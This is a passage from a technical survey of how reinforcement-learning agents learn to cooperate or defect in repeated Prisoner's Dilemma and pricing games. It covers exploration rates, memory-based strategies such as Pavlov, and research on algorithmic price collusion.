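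In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always profitable, but the gain can be small. In the running game with δ = 0.9, mutual cooperation forever is worth 9, and the target for an exploratory defection is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, only 0.1 more. The estimate for defection approaches this target in small steps and stays close to the value of cooperation for a long time. Xu and Zhao find that convergence slows steeply as g rises and this advantage shrinks. With α = 0.005 and ε = 0.00001, their simulated learners still reached mutual defection at g = 1.87, where the temptation to defect is weaker than in the running game.

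### The objection to the continuous-time model

Xu and Zhao question how well the continuous-time model describes actual Q-learners. It predicts that cooperation becomes more common as exploration falls, and that the discount factor makes no difference to how often the learners cooperate. Their simulations of the same game contradict both predictions at moderate values of g:

- With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.99, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for g up to about 1.6.
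- With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.01 also reduced it substantially in that range.
- With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.00001, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.005 confined cooperation to values of g from about 1.8 upwards.

They attribute this to the continuous-time model's use of expected changes, which keeps sellers' estimates equal if they start equal. Actual updates depend on which seller happened to explore, so the estimates diverge. The sellers may stay nearly symmetric for a long time, but once their estimates differ enough, they can fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave.

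The second result counts most against the model, because the simulation uses Banchio and Mantegazza's own settings except for the discount factor. The third is a weaker test than it appears. A smaller learning rate should bring the simulations closer to a model built on small steps, but at ε = 0.00001 each learner averages 100,000 rounds between exploratory draws. With δ = 0.99, the estimate for its greedy action covers most of the distance to its final value in about 2,000 rounds at α = 0.05 and about 20,000 at α = 0.005, so the estimate has usually almost settled before the next draw. Such learners are closer to the rare-exploration case that Xu and Zhao analyse. None of the three results overturns the original simulations at g = 1.8, where cooperation was common.

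### The order of the limits

The theorems can all be correct because they take the learning rate, the exploration rate and time to their limits in different orders:

| | Learning rate | Exploration rate | Time | Outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-time model | tends to zero first | fixed | long run of the resulting equations | mutual defection, or also a tie below the critical rate |
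| Stochastic stability | fixed | tends to zero last | infinitely many rounds at each ε | mutual defection |
| No exploration | fixed | zero | infinitely many rounds | either symmetric profile |
| Averaging learners | 1/n | fixed | infinitely many rounds | no lasting cooperation, endless switching not ruled out |

The continuous-time model lets the learning rate shrink toward zero while the exploration rate stays fixed. Chance differences between the sellers disappear in this limit, which is taken before considering their long-run behavior. The convergence theorem behind the model covers only a fixed stretch of rescaled time during which the greedy profile does not change. At a tie, Banchio and Mantegazza extend the path by a standard convention for equations with jumps. The model therefore cannot capture a rare run of luck that pushes the sellers into mutual defection after a million cycles.

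Stochastic stability takes the limit as time goes to infinity before the limit as ε goes to zero. At each exploration rate, the learners play long enough for every possible run of luck to occur many times, and only then does ε shrink. The theorem does not give the share of time that learners spend cooperating at ε = 0.1, or how low ε must be before mutual defection dominates. Q-learners with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 are in neither limit, and the evidence about them comes from simulations, where they mostly cooperate over 100,000 rounds at g = 1.8.

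A seller that changes its price once a day would need 274 years to complete 100,000 rounds, while one that changes it every second would need little more than a day. The long-run theorem therefore has no practical meaning for the daily seller, and even the seller that changes its price every second may not run long enough to converge when the discount factor is high.

### Softmax exploration

The result also depends on exploring all actions at a similar rate. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studied which outcomes are stochastically stable, meaning that they survive as players stop experimenting. According to Conjeaud's summary, mutual defection is the only such outcome under epsilon-greedy, whereas softmax (logit) exploration allows some cooperation, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate.

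Softmax makes a deviation less likely when the gap between the estimates is larger. Suppose δ = 0 and the temperature is 0.05. Two cooperating sellers that value cooperation at 0.9 and defection at 0.1 each defect about once in nine million rounds. In the Nash state the gap is 0.1, so each seller cooperates in about 12 per cent of rounds, and both cooperate in about one round in 70. Two simultaneous deviations from mutual defection are therefore much more likely than one deviation from cooperation, which reverses the comparison that favours defection under epsilon-greedy.

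Under softmax, cooperating sellers are more likely to defect if their estimate for defection is still high. If that estimate is 0.85 instead of 0.1, it is only 0.05 below the estimate for cooperation, and they defect with a probability of about 27 per cent. This is one reason why payoffs and learning rates matter under softmax. Dolgopolov derives a closed-form relationship between them that determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. Epsilon-greedy removes this dependence in the limit, because its uniform exploration floor does not vary with the gap between the estimates.

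### Updating every action at once

Spontaneous coupling disappears if a learner updates its estimates for both actions in every round. This synchronous updating requires the learner to work out what the action it didn't take would have earned against the same choice by its rival. Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous because it updates only the estimate for the action taken.

Whatever the rival does in the running game, defection would have earned 0.1 more than cooperation. The discounted future term is the same for both actions and cancels out. Let G be the estimate for defection minus the estimate for cooperation. Each synchronous update then gives

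new G = (1 − α) × G + α × 0.1.

If cooperation starts 0.8 ahead and α = 0.05, defection permanently overtakes it after 43 rounds. This requires no exploration and does not depend on what the rival does. The sellers can still switch to defection together, but the estimate for cooperation no longer goes out of date, because both estimates fall when the rival starts to defect.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for a broader class of learners in games with a dominant strategy, provided that a learner updates all its actions at the same speed. Xu and Zhao show that synchronous Q-learners in their class of games reach the Nash state from any starting point even without exploration.

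A market with two prices shows the difference between asynchronous and synchronous learning. Two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2, and customers buy a total of 3 minus the lower price. Each seller earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns 1.25, and its rival earns nothing. Asynchronous sellers that never explore can stay at the high price forever, as long as their estimate for the low price is below 1. Synchronous sellers at the high price calculate in every round that the low price would have earned 1.25, so they switch. Once both charge the low price, their estimate for the high price falls to 0 and they keep charging the low one.

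Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in simulations with 100 prices. Two firms sold identical goods that cost them 2 per unit, customers would pay up to 10, and the learners gave no weight to future profits. Synchronous learners quickly reached the Nash price, just above 2, while asynchronous learners settled well above it. With five firms, even asynchronous learners showed little tendency to keep prices high.

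Random exploration was a poor substitute for synchronous updating. Asker and colleagues let asynchronous learners explore for twice as long as they had needed to converge without exploration, then turned exploration off and waited for prices to settle. Prices fell only a little. This fits Xu and Zhao's finding that convergence under random exploration can take far longer than any ordinary run. Prices fell much more when the learners' updates used the fact that customers buy less at higher prices. With this fact, a learner can put bounds on the profits other prices would have earned, even if it cannot calculate them exactly.

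In the simulations, synchronous updating required the rival's price and a correct model of demand, which a seller may not have, whereas asynchronous learners needed only their own price and profit. Hiding rivals' prices from pricing software could therefore make high prices more likely in these markets. However, synchronous updating does not always make learners compete more. Asker and colleagues found that prices could exceed the Nash level even with synchronous updating when learners valued future profits and could react to earlier prices. Xu and Zhao also cite simulated auctions with three unequal bidders in which synchronous updating reduced competition, which they attribute to the game's several equilibria.

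Banchio and Mantegazza propose that auction organizers tell each bidder afterwards which outcomes and prices it could have obtained with other bids. This need not reveal every competitor's bid. For a single item, the lowest bid that would have won is enough, and they note that Google already reports this figure to bidders in its display advertising auctions. The proposal works only if the bidders' software uses the report to update its estimates for bids it did not make.

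## Learners that remember the previous round

Cooperation can survive a permanent exploration floor when learners can react to the previous round. Without memory, mutual defection is the only resting point of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner that remembers one round can punish a defection and then forgive it, which adds a cooperative resting point.

### States and strategies

For a learner with one round of memory, the state is the pair of actions the two players took in the previous round. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the learner's own action first. A Q-learner keeps an estimate for each action in each state, so it stores eight estimates instead of the two it would need without memory. It applies the epsilon-greedy rule to the two estimates for the current state.

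The greedy actions in the four states make up the learner's strategy. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and two learners can combine them in 16 × 16 = 256 ways. Four of the strategies matter most here:

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |

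Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats an action that earned a good reward (0.9 or 1 in the running game) and switches after a bad one (0 or 0.1). Suppose two Pavlov learners are cooperating and one of them explores by defecting. The explorer earns 1 and its partner earns 0. In the next round both defect and earn 0.1, and after that both cooperate again. Compared with continued cooperation, the explorer gains 0.1 in the first round and loses 0.8 in the second. If nobody explores again, defecting lowers its discounted total reward when the discount factor δ is above 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

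Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call a strategy a fixed point if it is greedy with respect to the estimates it produces against a copy of itself. Only three strategies can meet this condition: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, cannot meet it because a learner facing a tit-for-tat player does better by always cooperating if δ is above 0.111 and by always defecting if δ is lower.

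### How exploration weakens Pavlov

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (September 2026) proves that epsilon-greedy Q-learning has a stable resting point with a given greedy profile if, in every state, each learner's greedy action has a strictly higher value than the alternatives, given that the other learners keep exploring. The expected updates then cancel out any small disturbance to the estimates. If an alternative has a higher value in any state, no resting point with that greedy profile exists.

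For two Pavlov learners in the running game, the test comes down to whether cooperation is worth more than defection after CC or DD:

δ × (1 − ε) × (0.8 − 0.9ε) > 0.1.

The right side is the immediate gain from defecting. On the left, 0.8 − 0.9ε is the advantage of starting a round after matching actions instead of different ones. Exploration reduces this advantage because the partner sometimes departs from Pavlov, defecting after matching actions and cooperating after different ones. The factor 1 − ε appears because the partner's exploration also makes the next state depend less on the learner's choice.

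Exploration also triggers punishment by accident. At ε = 0.1, exactly one of the two learners departs from its greedy action in 9.5 per cent of rounds, and a round of intended mutual defection follows each time. The table gives the discount factor that Pavlov needs and the long-run results for a pair that keeps playing it:

| Exploration rate | Pavlov is a fixed point if δ is above | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Reward per round |
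|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.157 | 82% | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.202 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.379 | 45% | 0.59 |

Above an exploration rate of about 0.61, Pavlov is not a fixed point for any discount factor. At a rate of 0.1, the requirement on the discount factor is still mild, and two Pavlov learners earn more than five times the 0.14 that two constant defectors would.

Grim trigger recovers much more slowly. After a single exploratory defection, both learners defect until they happen to explore cooperation in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average at ε = 0.1. It also stops being stable when learners give future rewards a lot of weight and explore rarely.

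The theorem describes only what happens near an equilibrium. The strategy of always defecting passes the same stability test at every exploration rate, so stability alone does not determine which of the two strategies the learners will adopt.

### From defection to Pavlov in self-play

Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can get from one to the other. They study self-play, in which both players choose actions from the same table of estimates. The players draw their actions independently, and the first player's rewards update the table.

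Their first theorem assumes no exploration. The learner starts out defecting in every state, and the last round was mutual defection. In the running game with δ = 0.6, the starting estimates must also meet these conditions:

- After DD, the estimate for cooperation is between 0.25 and 1.
- After CC, the estimate for cooperation is between 1 and 2.25, and it is higher than the estimate for defection after DD.

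Mutual defection forever is worth 0.25, mutual cooperation forever is worth 2.25, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 1.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. After mutual defection (DD), the initial estimates are 1.2 for defection and 0.5 for cooperation. After mutual cooperation (CC), they are 2.0 for defection and 1.5 for cooperation. The players start by defecting, and each reward of 0.1 lowers the estimate for defection after DD. After 33 rounds it drops below 0.5, so the players start to cooperate after DD. They still defect after CC, which is the lose-shift strategy, so they alternate between CC and DD. This lowers the estimate for defection after CC, which is below 1.5 after ten more rounds. The players then cooperate after CC as well, which makes their strategy Pavlov, and they keep cooperating.

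If the starting estimate for cooperation after DD were below 0.25, the players would defect forever. If the estimate for cooperation after CC were below 1, they would keep alternating. The theorem therefore depends on optimistic starting values, though its exact conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, Bertrand and colleagues suggest taking the starting values from a period of uniformly random play, which in the running game gives about 1.375 for defection and 1.275 for cooperation in every state. These values violate the conditions, but the players still reach Pavlov after nine rounds.

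The second theorem adds a constant exploration rate. If ε is low enough for Pavlov to be a fixed point, the learner reaches Pavlov or lose-shift with probability at least 1 − p, provided that the learning rate satisfies

α ≤ C × ln(1/ε) / ln(1/p), where C is a constant.

The number of rounds needed is of order 1/α. The proof bounds how many exploratory moves are likely in that time and how much each can change an estimate. If there are few enough of these moves, the estimates stay close to the path they would follow without exploration.

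This result is weaker than convergence to Pavlov, because two lose-shift players average only about 0.5 per round. The theorem also covers only the time needed to reach one of these strategies, and a later run of exploratory moves could lead the players back to defection.

In simulations with δ = 0.6 and payoffs equivalent to the running game's, Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of learning rate and exploration rate 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Cooperation was most likely when both rates were low. It never appeared at the highest exploration rate, which is 0.4 as defined here and 0.2 in their notation, where ε is the probability of the non-greedy action. They attribute this to Pavlov no longer being a fixed point at that rate, but with δ = 0.6 the condition above fails only above about 0.51. A more likely explanation is that frequent exploratory moves keep disturbing the estimates.

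The main limitation is self-play, because sharing one table keeps the players' strategies identical, while two competing firms would each have their own estimates. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which separate learners kept changing strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

### How long separate learners cooperate

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study two learners with separate tables and constant learning and exploration rates. Such learners never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure how much time the pair spends in cooperative strategy profiles. They track five of the 256 profiles, in which both learners use the same strategy: always defect, always cooperate, lose-shift, grim trigger or Pavlov. On average, the learners spent between 77 and 90 per cent of the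 time in these five profiles, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

They prove that if the learning rate is low enough, the learners keep returning to every profile in which each strategy is a best response to some strategy. This happens because exploration can by chance produce any finite sequence of actions, and a long enough sequence can make a learner's opponent appear to be playing any given strategy. The learner then adopts the best response to that strategy. Mutual defection is one of these profiles, and so is mutual Pavlov when Pavlov is a fixed point, so neither lasts forever. However, in the running game with δ = 0.6, the upper bound on the learning rate is at most about two millionths, whereas the simulations use rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

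To predict which strategy takes up more time, Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily random fluctuations can reverse a learner's ranking of its actions. For each equilibrium, they find the state in which the two actions' values are closest. In the running game, defection leads by 0.1 in every state when both learners always defect. For Pavlov, the smallest lead is

δ × (1 − ε) × (0.8 − 0.9ε) − 0.1.

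They predict that cooperation will dominate when Pavlov's smallest lead is larger than that of always defect. In the running game, this requires a discount factor above twice the minimum that makes Pavlov a fixed point. This threshold is 0.25 without exploration, 0.31 at ε = 0.1 and 0.76 at ε = 0.4. When ε is above about 0.47, the rule predicts defection for every discount factor.

This rule is a heuristic because it ignores the size of the fluctuations and the learning rate. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors (0.55 to 0.85), learning rates and exploration rates (0.1 to 0.2). They ran each combination from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. The cases included the running game at ε = 0.1, for which the rule predicts cooperation at all the discount factors tested.

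The macro F1 score measures how well the rule predicts outcomes, giving both outcomes equal weight. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. When outcomes were classified by the learners' strategies, the rule scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for each pair of learning and exploration rates. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near the boundary and on its cooperative side, the learners often took different actions from each other. The rule is therefore better at predicting where mutual defection stops dominating than where mutual cooperation dominates.

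It also became less accurate at lower rates, scoring 0.82 when the learning and exploration rates were both 0.025. Outside the study's main range, the starting values often still mattered after 200 million rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than six years to play that many rounds.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also reports simulations in which separate learners start by always defecting and switch to Pavlov. The learners use a discount factor of 0.999 and update their estimates from batches of 64 rounds. The paper attributes their switch away from defection to random variation between batches. But the exploration rate falls from 1 to 0.01 in these runs, so the runs do not show whether learners would also switch if the rate were constant.

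### The pricing experiment and its critics

The best-known experiment with learners of this kind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated Q-learners that set prices, remembered the previous round's prices, and explored less and less over time. The learners settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut, its rival cut its own price in response, and both later returned to high prices. This pattern looked like learned punishment, much like the round of mutual defection between Pavlov players.

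Meylahn and Schäfer report that Abada and Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) identify vanishing exploration as a key cause of the high prices. These critics argue that the apparent punishments may be artefacts of the learning process rather than evidence that the learners discovered a punishment strategy. This could happen if sellers rarely see a price cut once exploration has faded. When a researcher then forces one, they would respond using old estimates that they have had little chance to correct.

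Bertrand and colleagues, who include Calvano, point out in reply that learners without memory cannot retaliate, so a credible threat cannot sustain their cooperation. Pavlov players can retaliate, and if δ is at least 0.125 in the running game, Pavlov is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that following it is a best response after every possible history, including those that trigger punishment.

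The constant-exploration study by Meylahn and Schäfer answers the criticism more directly by showing that cooperation can dominate without vanishing exploration, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It does not show what caused the high prices in the 2020 experiment. With 15 prices, for instance, a seller would have 225 states and would need 3,375 estimates instead of eight, so each estimate would get far fewer updates. Meylahn and Schäfer add that long periods of cooperation do not by themselves amount to algorithmic collusion, because firms would also need an incentive to use these algorithms.

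Other objections concern the length of the experiment and the similarity of the sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that the learners in the 2020 experiment took about 1.5 million rounds to converge. When earlier studies paired trained learners with new partners, cooperation could fade at first and then return after roughly 40,000 rounds.

Luo and colleagues let sellers choose both a trained pricing policy and a rule for updating it during a limited number of rounds. When the sellers had equal costs, some equilibria still led to high prices. Among Q-learners, collusion weakened when the interaction was shorter or when the initial estimates were pessimistic. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between trained policies, which suggests that high prices need not depend on punishment. Unequal costs substantially reduced collusion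 once sellers could choose their strategies, whereas the 2020 experiment had found that collusion persisted when costs differed.

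## Choosing exploration rates when every learner is adapting

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the exploration rates, usually at the same value for every learner. A firm that runs its own pricing software sets its own rate and has no reason to care how that rate affects a rival. In the August 2026 version of his paper, Conjeaud models this choice as a game between two owners. Each owner picks a constant ε for a memoryless Q-learner, the learners play each other forever, and each owner receives its learner's long-run average reward.

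### What an owner can secure without exploring

Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this game in which the owners choose definite rates, both earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff, which is 0.1 per round in the running game. The theorem also covers auctions and price competition. Its proof depends on what happens when at least one learner is greedy (ε = 0).

Suppose a greedy learner plays against one that explores at ε = 0.1, both with a discount factor of 0. Eventually, the exploring learner defects for so long that the greedy learner's estimate for cooperation falls below 0.1. Defection never earns less than 0.1, so the greedy learner then defects forever. The exploring learner also comes to rank defection first, but it still cooperates in 5 per cent of rounds. The greedy learner therefore earns 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145 per round on average, while the exploring learner earns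 0.095.

If both learners are greedy, their starting estimates determine the outcome. Suppose both have a learning rate of 0.1 and start with the average reward of each action as their estimates, 0.45 for cooperation and 0.55 for defection. Three rounds of mutual defection lower the estimate for defection to 0.43. Both then cooperate, their estimate for cooperation rises towards 0.9, and they never defect again. Other starting estimates lead to permanent defection, but none gives either learner a long-run average reward below 0.1. Conjeaud draws the starting estimates at random from the whole range of possible values, so the expected reward is above 0.1.

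The theorem follows from these two cases. Two greedy learners are in equilibrium because an owner that started exploring would end up with less than 0.1. In any other equilibrium, both owners must explore, since the best response to a greedy learner is a greedy learner. Both must also earn more than 0.1, since an owner earning 0.1 or less could earn more if it stopped exploring.

The guarantee can be small. Against a rival with exploration rate ε, a greedy learner secures 0.1 + 0.45ε in the running game, far below the 0.9 from mutual cooperation. Conjeaud calls a pair of rates collusive if both owners earn more than the Nash payoff. By that definition, rates of 0.1 are collusive even when both learners always rank defection first, because their occasional exploratory cooperation brings each of them 0.14 per round. These rates are not in equilibrium, since either owner could raise its payoff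 from 0.14 to 0.145 by setting its learner's rate to zero.

The result also depends on what owners may choose. If they can also set the starting estimates, they can make a learner defect forever, and two such learners are in equilibrium at exactly 0.1. Conjeaud considers this case pathological because the learners no longer learn. But a real firm can install software that charges a fixed low price, so the theorem does not show that competition between pricing programs must keep prices high.

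### Why owners explore too much

Conjeaud also simulated a market with 15 prices between the Nash price and the monopoly price. He tried 40 exploration rates for each owner and ran every pair of rates 50 times, with two million rounds per run. He found two equilibria, one in which both learners were greedy and one in which both owners explored more than would have maximized their joint profit. The owners' best responses led away from the greedy equilibrium and towards the other.

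The running game shows what an owner gains from a higher rate. If both owners use ε = 0.1, each earns 0.86 while both learners rank cooperation first and 0.14 while both rank defection first. If owner 1 raises its rate to 0.2, the average rewards become:

| Greedy actions (learner 1, learner 2) | Owner 1, ε = 0.2 | Owner 2, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| defect, cooperate | 0.945 | 0.095 |
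| cooperate, defect | 0.055 | 0.905 |
| defect, defect | 0.135 | 0.185 |

During mutual cooperation, owner 1 gains 0.005 per round from its extra defections, and owner 2 loses 0.045. The larger gain comes from the second row. A learner that explores more updates its estimate for defection more often, so it tends to be the first to rank defection above cooperation, and it exploits its partner until the partner's ranking changes too. In simulations of a slightly less cooperative game (β = 0.85, γ = 0.15), Conjeaud found that when mutual cooperation gave way to one-sided defection, the learner with the higher exploration rate was usually the defector. These one-sided phases also lasted longer when that learner's rate was higher.

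Raising either rate hurts the pair by shortening the phases of mutual cooperation. Above a critical exploration rate these phases disappear and exploration only lowers its owner's payoff, as the last row shows, so owners stop well short of ε = 1. With the running payoffs, the average equilibrium rate was 0.079. The jointly best rate was lower, but it stayed above zero in the more cooperative games. Conjeaud connects this with the exploration that learners need to start cooperating.

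More owners make the problem worse. In a version where each learner's reward is its average over games with all the others, equilibrium rewards fell towards the Nash payoff as the number of owners rose. They fell much less when Conjeaud fixed every exploration rate at 0.079. In a large group, one owner's exploration has little effect on cooperation, so each owner has less reason to limit it.

These equilibria are estimates from noisy simulations of at most two million rounds, while the theorem concerns infinitely long play. The simulations are better evidence for the direction of the incentives than for the exact rates firms would choose.

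### Holding policies fixed while learning

Owners of cooperating machines, such as robots working on a shared task, want each learner to explore without misleading the others. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide play into exploration phases. Throughout a phase, each learner follows one policy, except that it chooses actions uniformly at random at a fixed rate. It updates its estimates in every round but uses them to reconsider its policy only when the phase ends. If its policy is then no longer close to the best according to its estimates, it either switches to a better one or, with a fixed probability called inertia, keeps the old one for another phase.

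During a phase, every learner faces a fixed mixture of the others' actions, so spontaneous coupling cannot arise, and in the running game defection has the higher average reward except by chance. At ε = 0.1, a cooperating seller facing a cooperating rival defects about 15 times in a phase of 300 rounds. The average reward from those defections has a standard error of about 0.05, so the seller would usually find that defection earns more.

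Inertia, the probability that a learner keeps its current policy even when another would do better, prevents learners from switching together forever. Suppose two learners choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If their choices currently differ, either learner would do better by switching alone, but if both switch, their choices still differ. With an inertia of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that exactly one switches, which makes their choices match.

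Arslan and Yüksel prove that in weakly acyclic games, play reaches an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired if the phases are long enough. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of policies, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. Games in which all players share the same reward are weakly acyclic, and so is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Matching pennies is not, because its best replies cycle.

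They tested the method on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players saw a signal of whether both had cooperated in the previous round. The signal was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is cooperating only after a good signal. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the learners were at one of these equilibria in 26 per cent of phases when a phase lasted 10 rounds, 78 per cent at 50 rounds, 93 per cent at 100 and 99 per cent at 1,000. These figures combine the two equilibria, so they don't show how often the learners cooperated.

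The theorem requires a small enough exploration rate, and longer phases cannot make up for a rate that is too high. In the climbing game at ε = 0.1, longer phases would only make the learners more likely to stop at Row's b and Column's c, which is not a Nash equilibrium. The safe rate depends on payoffs that the learners do not know in advance.

### Adapting gradually with a fixed exploration rate

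Martucci and colleagues removed this limit on ε in November 2026. Their learners also keep their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, but they evaluate each action assuming they will keep exploring afterwards. Standard Q-learning instead adds the value of the best next action, as if exploration were about to stop. With large enough batches, the learners reach a resting point with high probability at any ε between 0 and 1, if the game with exploration is itself weakly acyclic. The method does not solve the climbing game, where Row's b and Column's c form such a resting point at ε = 0.1.

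After each batch, the learners move the estimates that guide their actions only part of the way towards the newly learned values. If the step is a quarter, an estimate of 0.5 with a new value of 0.9 becomes 0.6. Small steps can affect which equilibrium the learners reach, but not which equilibria exist.

Martucci and colleagues show this for learners that remember only whether both players cooperated in the previous round. In the running game at ε = 0.1, their formulas imply that grim trigger is an equilibrium alongside always defecting for discount factors between about 0.13 and 0.79. Below that range, future rewards count too little to deter defection. Above it, a learner facing grim trigger does better by cooperating even after a defection, because its partner's exploration may restore cooperation.

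Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, one learner always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each would do better by adopting the other's strategy, so whichever switches first determines the equilibrium. If learners jump straight to the new values, each is equally likely to switch first. If they move in very small steps, the one with more to gain usually switches first. After mutual cooperation, the defector's new values favour cooperation by 0.52, while the grim-trigger player's new values favour defection by only 0.1, so the pair ends up at grim trigger with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.1/0.52 ≈ 0.90. At a discount factor of 0.15, the defector gains only about 0.02 by switching, and the probability of reaching grim trigger falls to about 0.09.

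Small steps, which engineers usually choose for stability, can make cooperation either more or less likely here. Averaged over all starting strategies, jumping straight to the new values leads to grim trigger with probability 1/4. With partial steps, the probability can be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4. These probabilities assume that each batch gives exact values, and Martucci and colleagues have not measured how sampling errors would change them.

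### Large groups

In a group of thousands, somebody is exploring in almost every round. This need not be a problem if rewards depend smoothly on the share of learners choosing each action. *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) studies games of this type, in which it does not matter who takes which action. Its stage learners keep one action for 1/ε² rounds, except that in each round they try another action with total probability ε. They then adopt the action with the highest average reward in that stage and discard the older data. At ε = 0.05, a stage lasts 400 rounds and includes about 20 exploratory ones.

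Suppose a share e of the learners have picked the wrong action. Correcting them would lower the shares of some actions by at most e in total and raise others by the same amount, so the sizes of the changes add up to at most 2e. Exploration adds at most 2ε. The actual distribution of actions is therefore within 2(e + ε) of its target. If everyone should defect, 2 per cent are mistaken and ε is 0.05, then 6.8 per cent cooperate in an average round. The distance from the target is then 0.136, just under the bound of 0.14.

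The bound does not depend on the number of learners. Kash and colleagues prove that stage learners follow nearly the same path as simultaneous, approximately best replies if those replies would lead the group to an equilibrium. They contrast their result with an earlier method whose proof requires an exploration rate of order 1/N for N learners, so that essentially one learner explores at a time. The smoothness condition excludes games like the team task that fails whenever one member is missing.

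In simulations by Kash and colleagues, learners chose how much effort to contribute, and rewards depended on the average contribution. With ε = 0.05 and stages of 250 rounds, a group of two behaved chaotically, a group of ten learned but made frequent mistakes, and a group of a hundred converged quickly. In the largest group, exploration itself caused nearly all the remaining distance from equilibrium. When each learner's reward depended on one randomly chosen partner, convergence took about 20,000 rounds. Kash and colleagues suggest publishing statistics on the group's behavior, since learners that can calculate their expected rewards from them need far fewer observations.

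### Exploring together with a shared seed

Sometimes the learners need information about rounds in which everyone takes the same action. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) presents an algorithm in which each learner estimates what an action is worth if everyone takes it, and updates that estimate only when all actions match. In the running game, each learner compares 0.9 for mutual cooperation with 0.1 for mutual defection and chooses cooperation.

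Learners that explore independently rarely produce the necessary rounds, in which they all try the same action. If N learners have m actions each and none currently ranks a particular action first, the probability that they all choose it in a given round is (ε/m)^N. For ε = 0.1, two actions and five learners, that is about 3 rounds in 10 million.

Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this by giving every learner the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. During training, all learners choose uniformly at random, but the shared seed makes them choose the same action in every round. Each of the m actions then gets 1/m of the updates, however many learners there are. After training, the learners stop exploring.

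The method was tested on a simulated lake fishery with eight possible catch sizes, where overfishing destroys the stock. Groups of 5 and of 200 learners with a shared seed kept the fishery going for the full 12 months and caught 120 tons each. With independent exploration at ε = 0.5, the group of 5 lasted 5.4 months on average and the group of 200 only one month. Ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month at either group size.

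The method assumes that every participant uses it. If one participant always defects, a Kant-Q learner never observes a round of full cooperation, so it cannot update its estimate for cooperating. Its behaviour then depends on its starting values, and it may keep cooperating with the defector indefinitely.

### Softmax learners with enough exploration

Softmax exploration offers a different guarantee. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that a continuous-time version of softmax Q-learning has a unique resting point and converges to it in any game, provided that every learner's temperature is above

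(N − 1) × (the influence bound).

The influence bound is the most that one opponent can change the reward of any of a learner's actions by switching its own action. In the running game, an opponent that switches from cooperation to defection always lowers the learner's reward by 0.9, so with two learners the temperature must be above 0.9.

With that much exploration, the payoffs barely affect which action a learner chooses. Defection is always worth 0.1 more than cooperation, so at a temperature of 0.9 each learner settles on cooperating with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1/0.9)) ≈ 0.47. Higher temperatures bring this closer to 0.5. Each learner earns about 0.48 per round, compared with 0.1 at the Nash equilibrium.

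The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so softmax learners may also converge at lower temperatures. Convergence is not always desirable. Hussain and colleagues give a condition under which learners that never settle earn more in total than they would at equilibrium, and in some of the games they tested, extra exploration makes learners converge but lowers their total rewards.

### Setting and supervising exploration rates

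An owner that controls all the learners can set their exploration rates for the benefit of the group. It can hold policies fixed long enough to collect a useful number of exploratory rewards from each action, and check whether the best joint action survives the others' exploration. It can also give the learners a shared seed. Competing firms that agreed on a shared seed would be coordinating deliberately, which independent learners do not do.

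Sellers could also share seeds by accident. If two competitors ran copies of the same epsilon-greedy program with identical seeds, starting estimates and tie-breaking rules, they would always act alike, even in exploratory rounds. Like identical learners that never randomize, they would keep ranking cooperation first, at any constant ε below 1. The proof that constant exploration prevents averaging learners from settling on cooperation relies on independent random draws, so a supervisor needs to check the random seeds as well as the exploration rates.

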